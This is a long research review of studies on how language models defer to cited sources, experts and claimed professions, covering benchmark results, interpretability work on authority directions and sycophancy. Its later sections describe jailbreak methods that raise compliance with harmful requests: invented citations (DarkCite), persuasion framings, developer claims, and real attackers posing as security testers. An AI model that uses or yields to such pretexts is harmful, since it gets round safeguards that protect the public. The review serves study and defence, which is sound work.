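AuthorityBench extends FalseCite, a narrower dataset that Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) describe in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*. FalseCite has about 82,000 false claims from general knowledge and science. Mao and colleagues gave three models each claim alone, then with a randomly chosen source, then with a source that software had matched to the topic. The sources were well-known names such as Harvard Medical School and *The Wall Street Journal*.

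| Model | No citation | Random source | Matched source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 77.9% | 70.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 53.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 63.6% | 61.0% |

Citing a source increased hallucinations in all three models, and a random source increased them more than a suitable one, the opposite of what a forger would expect. The experiment included no true claims, so it can't show whether citations made the models more credulous or just less accurate.

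The measurement is also weaker than in AuthorityBench. Mao and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, without internet access, and it was right only 75.2% of the time on a standard test of spotting hallucinations. In one of their examples, the prompt attributes to the World Health Organization the claim that water falling from the sky is called "erosion". GPT-4o-mini replied that the correct word is precipitation, but treated the WHO data as real. Mao and colleagues describe this as a fabricated attribution with a valid correction. The model was wrong about the source, but it did not accept the false claim.

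GPT-4o-mini's rate rose by nearly 40 points on false claims, whereas GPT 5.4 mini's fell in AuthorityBench. The newer model may be more sceptical, or models may be swayed by a famous institution but not by an unfamiliar surname and journal. The two experiments also used different judges, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

### Invented people and invented registries

Training data contains a lot about real subjects such as pop groups and real sources such as Harvard, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a source. Schuster and colleagues avoided this by inventing both the facts and the sources. They tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of tables. The two tables in each pair described the same fictional person, organisation or place but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to say which version was right. In the main experiment,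 they attributed each table to an invented government office, newspaper, named person or social media user.

They first measured the probability *P* that a model chose table A when neither table had a source, and then measured it again with sources attached:

source preference = *P*(A with sources) − *P*(A without sources).

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 52% without sources. When table A is labelled as coming from a civil registry and table B as coming from a social media user, the probability of A rises to 70%. The preference score is 0.70 − 0.52, or 18 points in the registry's favour. A score of zero would mean that the labels made no difference. Schuster and colleagues showed each pair of tables in both orders, because many models tend to favour either the first or the second table, and averaged the scores over all the pairs.

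Government offices ranked first overall and newspapers second, and 11 of the 13 models put both above individuals and social media users. The ranking held when models could say that the question had no answer, although most rarely did.

All 13 models also preferred a table with any of these sources to one that said "No source available". When Schuster and colleagues replaced that notice with a blank space, the advantage shrank, so part of the original effect came from the notice, which drew attention to the missing source. For individuals, the remaining advantage varied from model to model, so an attacker can't assume that a made-up username is better than no source.

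Among sources of the same type, every model favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. This preference disappeared when the same kind of number appeared as an article ID, so the models were not just responding to big numbers. An academic title had little effect on most models, which only slightly preferred "Prof. Evan Mason" to "Mr. Jared Baker".

### Repeating the weaker source

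Repetition easily overturns the ranking. When Schuster and colleagues set one government table against two identical tables from different social media users, all 13 models switched to the social media version, and the preference score moved by 33.9 points on average. It still moved by 30.0 points when both tables came from the same user. But when a single table listed both users as its sources, the score moved by only 6.2 points and the models still preferred the government version.

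So the models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to how many people supported it. This helps an attacker, because copying a passage is easier than faking a convincing government source. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

To counter the effect of repetition, Schuster and colleagues trained a model to answer as if the repetition were not there. They used two copies of Gemma-3-4B, a fixed teacher and a student. The teacher received a prompt with two conflicting tables, while the student received the same prompt with one table repeated. Training pushed the student's answer probabilities towards the teacher's. A second training objective, weighted 0.2 against 0.8 for the first, kept the student close to the teacher on prompts without repetition.

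The student model was trained on newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested on government offices and social media users, with an added instruction to consider credibility. When a government table was set against a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a 79.2% reduction. The model's ordinary preference for the government table also fell, from 29.6 points to 21.5, so about 72.5% of that preference remained. When a government table was set against a repeated social media table, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

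These are good results, but they come from one small model and exact copies of tables. It is unknown whether the training would still work if an attacker reworded the second copy. The training is also designed to preserve the preference for government sources, so a document with a forged government label would keep its advantage.

### Looking like research

A source can also seem authoritative because of how it is written. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested deep research agents, which search many times and then write a long report. They gave the agents documents supporting a false conclusion, and varied the institution behind the documents and the writing style. Across six combinations of agent software and model, the final report adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the institution had high authority, 57.7% with medium authority and 46.2%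 with low authority.

Style made a bigger difference. With a high-authority institution throughout, the rate was 61.0% for documents written like academic papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. Blogs had a higher rate than news articles even though readers usually consider newspapers more reputable, perhaps because the blogs read more like analysis. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which Zhu and colleagues tested separately, was much more sensitive to a low-authority institution, with rates of 54%, 46% and 8% for high, medium and low authority.

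A description of a sound method can make numbers that can't be right more believable. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure. In one version, an analyst reported that a survey of 2,400 customers put retention between 74.97% and 75.03% with 95% confidence. For a sample of that size, the margin should be about 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 1.7 points either way, not 0.03.

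All six models nearly always caught this error when they reviewed the analyst's claim alone, but they mostly did not act on it in the four-way conversation. Across three subjects, when the analyst disagreed with everyone else, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Unsuitable technical jargon added almost no influence. A forger needs a plausible description of a method, but the arithmetic doesn't seem to have to be right.

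### Why does rank matter in some experiments and not in others?

Khurana and colleagues also sorted the publications in their invented citations into four tiers of prestige, but the tier made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with Mammen and colleagues' finding that a physician's wrong endorsement did far more damage than a first-year student's. It also conflicts with Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues' *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026). They asked eight models to choose the best of ten computer science papers for a query, then swapped the author, venue and citation details between prestigious and obscure papers while leaving titles and abstracts unchanged.

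| Study | What changed | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Mammen and colleagues | First-year student or physician endorses a wrong answer (DeepSeek-R1 8B, MedQA) | 33.7 points of accuracy |
| Jinadu and colleagues | Prestigious papers keep or lose their own details | Share of picks falls from 52.1% to 32.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | High- or low-authority institution | 14.8 points of adoption |
| Schuster and colleagues | Academic title or none | Slight in most models |
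| Khurana and colleagues | Four tiers of publication | 0.5 to 3.7 points, in no consistent order |

In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, 39.2% of recommendations changed after the swap. Some of those changes may be chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which usually add some randomness, and Jinadu and colleagues don't report rerunning unchanged prompts. The fall in the table is better evidence. Prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates, so the models chose them about as often as chance would predict when the papers didn't carry their own details. In a pilot with three small models, the venue had the most influence of the five signals tested, and the authors' institution had almost none.

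Differences between the models tested can't fully explain the conflicting results. Llama 3.1 8B showed no consistent response to prestige in AuthorityBench, but it changed 63.2% of its recommendations in Jinadu and colleagues' test, more than any other model. Rank also mattered in Mammen and colleagues' prompts, which contained only one endorser, so a model doesn't need to see two sources side by side to respond to rank.

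The size and visibility of the difference are more promising explanations. The words "student" and "board-certified physician" make a large gap obvious, but a model may not recognize from names alone that two journals belong to different tiers. Jinadu and colleagues tested sources ranging from leading conferences to preprints, and their prompt also gave citation counts and a measure of how often others cite each author. Likewise, Schuster and colleagues' models responded to popularity when the prompt stated it as a number.

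A source's relevance to the question probably matters too. A physician is likely to know the answer to a medical exam question, and a civil registry is likely to have a person's date of birth. A professor of an unstated subject has no special knowledge of a stranger's birthday, so it makes sense that "Prof." has only a weak effect there. The title could still have a stronger effect on a question in the professor's own field. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) likewise reports that preferences between real-world sources depend on the model and the context, and can completely outweigh the content.

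Finally, the flat result in AuthorityBench may partly come from averaging. Suppose citing a famous journal makes a model 10 points more likely to accept any claim. Errors would fall by 10 points on true claims and rise by 10 on false ones, so the average over both wouldn't change. Khurana and colleagues appear to combine true and false claims when they report results for each tier, which could hide this effect.

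A source's authority can also affect different kinds of doubtful claims in opposite directions. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), more authoritative sources made four models more accepting of clearly false claims but less accepting of absolutist ones. Pooling the two kinds of claims would make the effect of authority look weaker than it is. Khurana and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could compare the prestige tiers for true and false claims separately.

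## What inside a model makes it defer to authority?

In several language models with public weights, researchers have found patterns of internal activity that partly control deference to authority, but nobody has found a single part of a model that accounts for it. The patterns for following a source and for agreeing with the user overlap heavily, but in some models changing one has much less effect on the other.

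### Activations and directions

A model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, so any change to it has a size and a direction. If citing an expert tends to shift the activations in one particular direction, that direction may be how the model represents that an expert was cited. The simplest way to find it is to run many prompts with and without the expert, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other.

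Mammen and colleagues compared writing styles. They took about 30 questions in each of three fields and prepared correct answers in the style of different ranks, without saying who had written them. On the gene-editing method CRISPR, the expert version mentions the bacterial immune system, while the novice version compares it to find-and-replace in a Word document. Their direction at each layer is

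*v* = mean activation for expert-style answers − mean activation for novice-style answers.

Mammen and colleagues subtracted a direction associated with expert writing from the models' activations on medical questions where a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Accuracy moved back towards its level without the endorsement. Adding the direction made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. These effects are surprising because the endorsements contained only a job title, not expert prose, and they suggest that models represent expert writing and expert titles in related ways. But the expert answers were also more formal, and Mammen and colleagues don't report subtracting a random direction of the same size for comparison.

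Kumar and Chopra used a contrast closer to the behaviour itself. They used their trivia questions with no note (*N*) and with the "verified source" endorsing either the correct answer (*C*) or the wrong one (*W*). Writing μ for the average activations in each condition, their authority direction is

*v* = (μ_C − μ_N) + (μ_W − μ_N), rescaled to length 1.

Including correct endorsements stops the direction from simply representing wrong answers. But the neutral prompts had no note, so the direction combines the source's authority with the presence of any endorsement.

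### Removing a direction

Projection removal deletes the part of the activations that lies along a direction. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* has length 1, the new activations are

*h*′ = *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*,

where *h*·*v* measures how far *h* extends along *v*, and α sets how much of that to remove.

For example, let *h* = (2, 1), *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 1. Then *h*·*v* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so we subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and get *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). Now *h*′·*v* = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so *h*′ has no component along *v*, and the part of *h* at right angles to *v* is unchanged. Mammen and colleagues' method instead subtracts the same amount regardless of how far the activations extend along the direction.

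### Are following a source and agreeing with a user the same thing?

Kumar and Chopra fitted one direction to wrong endorsements from the verified source and another to wrong endorsements from a user claiming expertise. As a control, they fitted a third to the model's general assistant persona, from the difference between its normal behaviour and its role-play of other characters. They then removed each direction separately. The table shows the resulting change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

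| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses wrong answer | User endorses wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction mostly reduced compliance with the source, and removing the user direction mostly reduced compliance with the user. In OLMo-3.1, however, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did.

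The source and user directions are almost parallel. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, is about 0.90 in OLMo-3.1, 0.91 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. At 0.995, removing the user direction leaves only about 10% of the length of any shift along the source direction (√(1 − 0.995²) ≈ 0.10), yet doing so lowered GPT-OSS's compliance with the source by only 9.4 points. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the two directions share a large component that represents an endorsement, and that the small remainder depends on who made it. This fits the results, but they didn't isolate the shared component, and the explanation requires that very small remainder to have a very large effect.

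Their second test, the attribution patch, deals with this more directly. They used 800 questions to compute the average shift *s* caused by the source's endorsement and the average shift *u* caused by the user's. They then took the difference *s* − *u*, removed its component along the average of *s* and *u*, and added the result to the activations for the endorsement, leaving the text unchanged. Depending on the sign of the added vector, the model's internal representation of a source's statement becomes more like that of a user's statement, or the reverse.

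The patch worked in both directions. GPT-OSS followed the source 50.0 points more often than the user. Shifting the source's statement towards the user cut compliance with the source by 30.5 points, and the opposite shift raised compliance with the user by 32.0. In the three models tested, the first shift closed 55% to 61% of the gap. Kumar and Chopra fixed the settings in advance and used 512 new questions, so this is better evidence than the removal experiment. It still needs independent replication, because some of the figures are suspiciously neat. In OLMo-3.1, the first shift's effect is exactly 14.0 points at both layers next to the chosen one and exactly 7.0 points at both layers two away.

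### Would training against sycophancy fix both?

Training against sycophancy typically teaches a model to keep its answer when a user disagrees. If source endorsements partly work through a different mechanism, a model could learn this and still follow a source that is wrong. This may explain why GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 followed the source far more than the user, but Kumar and Chopra couldn't inspect either model's activations to check.

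They also tried a standard method of steering models away from sycophancy, but it reduced compliance with wrong sources by only 3 to 17 points. It also reduced compliance with wrong users by less than 3 points, so we can learn little from this test about what an effective treatment for sycophancy would do.

There is also evidence that giving in to users and deferring to reliable sources depend on some of the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) looked for the weights that most supported giving in to users. In each of two small open models, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero. On new questions with familiar wording, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to users 37.5% of the time instead of 57.4%. It also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and software tools, although the search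 had used no examples with such sources. When they repeated the search using only reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples.

They found a similar connection in the behaviour of newer commercial models. Instructions that warned only about deferring to users made the models less willing to follow both users and sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87).

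The two kinds of deference therefore seem to share some mechanisms but not all. Training against sycophancy may well reduce deference to sources too, but a developer can't assume the reduction will be large enough.

### Where a single direction fails

Kumar and Chopra also added their authority direction to prompts that contained no endorsement. At the most effective settings, this flipped 58.8% of OLMo-3.1's correct answers, 32.7% of GPT-OSS's, 19.0% of OLMo-2's and 16.1% of Qwen3.5's. Random directions had almost no effect. Kumar and Chopra conclude that the authority direction is a cause of the behaviour.

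However, it is unclear what the models were deferring to, since nothing in the prompt endorsed either answer. With only two options, a model that lost confidence in the right one would naturally choose the other. Adding the direction also raised the share of long conversations in which GPT-OSS gave in to a user's false premise, from 39% to 91%. But in an example that Kumar and Chopra print, the model's later replies fall into repetitive loops. The automated judge scored these as failing to reject the premise, so some of the apparent deference may just be a malfunction.

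The method failed on Gemma-4, even though the verified-source note strongly affected that model's answers. Adding the direction flipped at most 10.6% of answers, and 1.7% when Kumar and Chopra repeated the run. The direction tracked whether the prompt contained an endorsement but did not control whether the model followed it. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced compliance with the source by 70.1 points, slightly more than removing the source direction (65.9). Kumar and Chopra therefore exclude OLMo-2 from their claim that the two kinds of deference are separate.

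Joswin and colleagues pose a more direct challenge, concluding that the three small models they studied have no general-purpose direction for trusting someone more. They took medical questions on which a physician's hint had flipped a model's answer, and measured how the hint changed the activations at a late layer, just before the answer. When they removed the hint and added each question's own change to the activations, they reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips, but adding the average change over all the questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random direction.

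Where they measured may partly explain this. Just before the answer, the change caused by a physician endorsing option B probably includes something like "answer B". Averaging it with the changes for A, C and D would cancel out the most useful part. Kumar and Chopra fitted their authority direction for Qwen3.5 at layer 5 of 64, on the endorsed answer within the note, probably well before the model had settled on its own answer. An averaged direction could work there and fail later, but testing this would require trying both positions in the same model.

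Joswin and colleagues also claim that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model. They trained small classifiers to read the correct letter from the model's activations on questions without a hint. On questions where the hint flipped Gemma-2-9B's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This shows that the activations now indicated the wrong letter, but not that the model had lost the knowledge behind the right one. In one of their examples, Gemma-2-9B correctly works out a patient's urine chemistry in writing, then chooses the physician's option even though it contradicts that work.

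### Removal as a remedy

As a possible remedy, Kumar and Chopra tried removing the part of the authority direction that does not overlap with the assistant direction. They tested this on trivia questions and PIQA, a set of questions about physical common sense, without refitting the direction for PIQA. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer that the source endorsed.

| Model | Trivia, before | Trivia, after | PIQA, before | PIQA, after |
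|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% | 5.2% | 57.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% | 44.0% | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% | 64.0% | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% | 53.3% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% | 55.8% | 97.7% | 97.1% |

Qwen3.5's result is impressive, but the other models still followed the source on at least 44% of trivia questions. Some of the corrections are also doubtful. For example, after removal, OLMo-3.1 still wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959 but then added a tag with the correct year, which the scoring software counted as a recovery.

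Kumar and Chopra detected no effect of removal on general ability, which they tested with 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, and 200 school mathematics problems. Samples this small could miss a loss of 6 to 14 points, depending on the model. The method also requires access to a model's activations while it runs, so a hospital could use it on an open model running on its own computers but not on a commercial model accessed over the internet.

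The most important question for the invented hospital is whether its assistant would still defer to the real pharmacy committee after the direction is removed. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether models still benefit from correct sources then. They fitted the direction partly to correct endorsements, so removing it may reduce that benefit.

Shapira and colleagues measured how their own intervention changed a reliable source's influence on a model, using the shift in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds the model gives an answer). In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the weights reduced the shift caused by a wrong claim from 6.49 to 3.88, and the shift caused by a correct claim from 6.14 to 2.86. If the model had initially given the wrong option a 5% chance, a shift of 6.49 would raise this to 97%, and a shift of 3.88 would raise it to 72%. The intervention thus removed 40% of the harmful shift and 53%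 of the helpful one. It worked better in Qwen2.5-7B, where it removed 36% of the harmful shift and 25% of the helpful one.

Other interventions have had similar costs. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports that steering a model away from sycophancy reduced its agreement with well-established facts, such as the Earth being round, by 20%. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist unsupported objections. On a fact-checking dataset, the model gave in to them 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes about 50 points less often when shown genuine evidence. The same kind of training improved both on another dataset, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also reports steering sycophantic agreement with almost no effect on genuine agreement.

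### How might training produce deference?

The usual explanation is that models learn deference from human text. A physician's statement about a drug is more likely to be right than a first-year student's, and other writers are more likely to repeat it. Tracking who said what would therefore help a model predict text. Joswin and colleagues say their models learned the medical hierarchy in training, but they tested only finished models, so their claim is a conjecture.

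Human feedback is another possible cause. Developers often ask people to compare answers, then train the model towards the answers those people prefer. If people prefer answers that agree with them or side with a respectable source, the model may learn to give such answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how this training could amplify a bias towards agreement, but describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational.

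Recent work suggests that feedback plays a smaller role. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models and found that it was largely established before training on human preferences, which often had little or no further effect. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that answers suggested to OLMo-2 began to influence it within the first few billion tokens of its initial training on text. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies disagree partly because they count changed answers. A model may change its answer more often because the user's claim influences it more or because it was less confident in its original answer, and later training mainly affects that confidence.

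These results suggest that human text is the more important cause of sycophancy. But they concern users' opinions and suggested answers, so applying them to physicians and verified sources is still a guess.

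## Does claiming a profession get a model to help with what it would refuse?

Claiming a profession sometimes helps. In the largest experiment so far, models complied with a risky request 35% of the time when a famous scientist made it and 25% of the time when a stranger did. There is less evidence on users who vouch for themselves, and it is mixed. A claimed profession made one small model more compliant but barely affected another, and in a set of real requests, people who stated their authorisation were refused more often than people who didn't.

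### Who is supposed to be the expert?

Suppose a visitor to the invented hospital wants the assistant to explain how to override a dose alert. He can claim to be a consultant. He can instead rely on someone else's authority, by saying that the head of pharmacy has approved the question or by citing a paper on the subject. Or he can tell the assistant to answer as a senior pharmacist would, which gives the model an expert persona but makes no claim about who is asking.

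Claiming a profession, claiming someone's approval, citing a paper and giving the model a persona don't give the assistant the same reason to help. If the visitor really were a consultant, he would be entitled to the answer. An approval from the head of pharmacy might entitle him to it, but a published paper wouldn't, because it isn't permission. Giving the model a persona is no evidence of entitlement, but it may still work, because a model writing as a character may produce things it would otherwise decline to write. Researchers often call all of these "authority", and few of their experiments test a user who simply states a profession.

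### A famous scientist in an invented scene

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked three reasoning models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, for help making one of six regulated substances, each from a different pharmacological category. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran each combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

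A language model then rated each answer as a refusal, a partial answer that left out key details such as quantities, or a full answer. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (a correlation of about 0.73). Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

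Compliance rose from 25% to 35% when the prompt appealed to authority. The prompt told the model that it was a chemistry student and that a famous scientist and an unknown woman were standing nearby. The unknown woman asked how to make the substance in the control version, and the scientist asked in the other. The comparison is clean because only the person asking changed. But the scientist died long ago, and no user claimed to hold a licence or a job. The experiment shows that a prestigious character in a story makes a refusal less likely, but it does not show that a user saying "I'm a pharmacist" does.

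Results for another of the seven principles suggest that expertise isn't the main factor. To test unity, Cialdini's term for shared identity, Meincke and colleagues used nearly the same scene, but the person asking was either an unknown woman or the student's sister. The models complied 23% of the time for the stranger and 45% for the sister, so a relative with no stated qualifications did better than one of history's best-known scientists. The models may have been responding to whether the scene gave them a reason to trust the person, or to how naturally a helpful reply would continue the story.

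A rise of 10 points is also modest compared with what an attacker can gain by asking again. If each plain request independently had a 25% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²), which is better than one request from the scientist. The real gain from repetition would be smaller, because the 25% is an average over models and substances with very different refusal rates.

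Meincke and colleagues also chose the six substances after a pilot, keeping only those that models neither always refused nor always helped with. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but the 10 points therefore apply to requests on which the models were already inconsistent. We can't tell from them whether authority would sway a model that refuses every time.

The earlier study *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects in GPT-4o mini, an older model without reasoning. Across 28,000 conversations, the same seven principles raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%. In one of the two requests, the user asked the model to insult them. The model complied 72% of the time when the user said a world-famous AI developer had promised it would help, and 32% of the time when the user attributed the promise to a man with no knowledge of AI.

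Meincke and colleagues think that reasoning models are more resistant, which could help explain the fall from 40 points to 10. In their reasoning, the newer models sometimes identified the attempt at persuasion. But the newer study also made a more serious request, and its authority was a character who made the request rather than an expert who vouched for the user. The 40 points may also overstate the famous man's influence, because the older study's control used a promise from a man described as ignorant, which may have put the model off. Hovland and Weiss acknowledged the same weakness in their own study.

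### Roles given to the model

The chemistry scene also gives the model the role of a student. This role is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them, but it may have raised compliance in both. There is some evidence that such roles matter.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which one model made unsafe requests to another. The researchers assigned both models roles, giving the requester either higher or lower status than the responder. Responders with the lower status complied more often. The requests came from a public collection that includes fairly mild items, such as asking for a dirty joke, and any degree of help counted as compliance. Because the roles were assigned, the responder never had to decide whether the requester's status was real. An attacker could try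 to recreate this arrangement by telling the hospital assistant that it is a junior nurse and that he is the consultant. This would combine a claim about himself with a role for the model, and an experiment would need to vary the two separately to find out which one increased compliance.

A persona can reduce refusals even when it has no connection with expertise. In a test based on a classic psychology experiment about favouring one's own group, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that models refused far less when given either of two personas than when given none. The personas seem to have described personality types, and only two were tried, so it is unclear whether any assigned role would have this effect. A name with no traits would be a good test. The models were also refusing a socially sensitive exercise, and refusals to give out dangerous information may be harder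 to reduce.

### References that don't exist

A user can also cite a publication to make a request seem legitimate. *The Dark Side of Trust* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes DarkCite, an attack that attaches an invented reference to a harmful request. It sorts the request by type of harm, then picks the kind of source most likely to work for that type, based on how often the topic appears in such sources in public training data and which sources have worked before. For example, models were more likely to help with malicious software when the reference was to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, than when it was to an encyclopedia. Another language model writes the reference, and the final prompt asks the target model to explain what the source contains.

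On a standard set of harmful requests, DarkCite succeeded with 76% of requests to Llama-2, 97% to GPT-3.5 and 83% to GPT-4. The same requests never succeeded when made directly to these models. DarkCite succeeded less often with Llama-3, on 45% of requests.

These rates overstate what the forged reference contributed. Yang and colleagues tried each request three times and counted a success if any attempt worked. If the attempts were independent, a 76% success rate over three would mean about 38% for each (1 − 0.62³ ≈ 0.76). DarkCite also rewords the request in neutral terms and turns it into a document-summarising task, and either change could get past a refusal without any reference. The direct requests were tried only once and had neither change, so they aren't a proper control.

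Comparing kinds of source is more informative because the rewording stays the same. References to research papers and code repositories worked better than references to blogs and news articles. In one printed example, a model refused to explain a crime when the request cited a social media post but agreed when it cited a research paper. The answer was a vague outline of the usual stages of such crimes, with nothing an attacker could use, so some of the successes may have been harmless.

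Yang and colleagues also proposed a defence in which the model checks the reference before answering. All the models in their study are now old, and the attack may work less well on newer ones, since Khurana and colleagues later found that invented citations made several of them more likely to reject a claim. But that finding concerned questions of fact, and a model that doubts a reference may still summarise its supposed contents, which is all that DarkCite asks for.

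### Users who vouch for themselves

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, come closest to testing a false claim of profession. They gave three small open models 11,712 prompts about food and eating disorders, each pairing a request with something the user said about the situation. In the deceptive prompts, the user falsely claimed professional authority, said that a specialist had already approved the request, or pretended to be asking for a friend. The false professional claim made Qwen-2.5-7B substantially more compliant, but Gemma-2-9B still refused most of the time.

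The paper's other results suggest that the lie was often unnecessary. When the user asked for a severely restrictive diet and said nothing worrying, Qwen complied every time, Gemma 95% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 84% of the time. When the context mentioned a disorder or gave a misleading reason for asking, compliance with risky requests fell to 30%, 17% and 3% respectively. A professional claim may therefore do little more than offset warning signs elsewhere in the message. In the hospital, a visitor who explains at length why he is entitled to know about dose alerts might do worse than one who asks as if it were routine.

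Models also refused more often when people truthfully stated their role or authorisation. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to models during a competition in which they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting answers too generic to be useful as refusals. The refusal rate was 21.8% when a student mentioned being on the defending team, taking part in the competition or having authorisation, and 11.6% otherwise.

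Students may have explained themselves only when their request sounded suspicious, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote the prompts without the statement of authorisation. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, which removes about four-fifths of the gap. The statement itself therefore seems to have caused most of the gap, provided the rewriting changed nothing else that mattered.

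Campbell and colleagues' results on stated authorisation come from a small sample. Given the overall refusal rate of 12.2%, fewer than 150 of the 2,390 prompts can have stated an authorisation. In the most striking result, models refused 50.0% of prompts that combined such a statement with words like "exploit", against 28.7% of prompts with those words alone. By the same arithmetic, the 50.0% comes from about ten prompts. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

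Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to get round their rules, because attackers so often make them. Such a claim might also just signal that the subject is sensitive. Either would explain why stating the claim plainly can backfire while a scientist in a story helps, since the story contains nothing that resembles a familiar excuse.

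A third result showed no clear effect of claiming a profession. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 50 harmless questions with a safety aspect, such as why one shouldn't mix certain cleaning products. They asked each question anonymously and then as a patient, a physician and a pharmacology researcher. They had predicted that experts would get fewer warnings. Warnings appeared in 90.8% of answers to anonymous questions, compared with 94.4% for physicians and 89.6% for researchers, and neither difference from the anonymous rate was statistically clear.

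On a separate set of medical questions, users who said they were physicians got longer answers than anonymous users (an average of 268 words against 188), but those who said they were patients got nearly as much (259). Giving any personal context seems to have mattered more than claiming to be a doctor. Sadi and colleagues regard the result on warnings as reassuring, but it is only mildly so, because no model had any reason to refuse these questions, and a model could still include its warnings while telling a supposed physician things it would withhold from a stranger.

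### "I am your developer"

Claiming to be the system's developer is bolder than claiming to be a doctor, because it suggests control over the model itself. Three of the five models that Abbas and Xu tested (Qwen, Mistral and Llama) accepted the claim only after questioning the user. Accepting the claim matters for refusals only if the model then gives the user something it wouldn't give an ordinary user.

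The results on this point are encouraging but weak, and there is only one per model. Qwen greeted the user as a returning member of its team and offered to help with the code. The only evidence that Qwen and Mistral gave no extra access is their own statements. Abbas and Xu ran no tools, and they didn't test this directly by repeating a request after the quiz that the same model had refused before.

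Llama 3.2, by contrast, said more about itself once it accepted the user as its developer. It claimed to see its own settings and the machines it ran on. At least some of this was invented, since it described cloud servers while running on a Windows computer. It still refused to give specific secrets, such as passwords for other services or the addresses of internal machines.

### Attackers who posed as security staff and students

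Real attackers have posed as professionals, most visibly in computer security. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what the company believes was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and presented the attacks as defensive testing. They also split the work into small tasks that looked routine on their own.

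Google's threat-intelligence group reported similar pretexts in the same month, in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). When the Gemini model refused to help one attacker, he said he was in a hacking competition and got useful answers. He then used the same excuse for other requests. An Iranian group posed as students working on university projects or papers.

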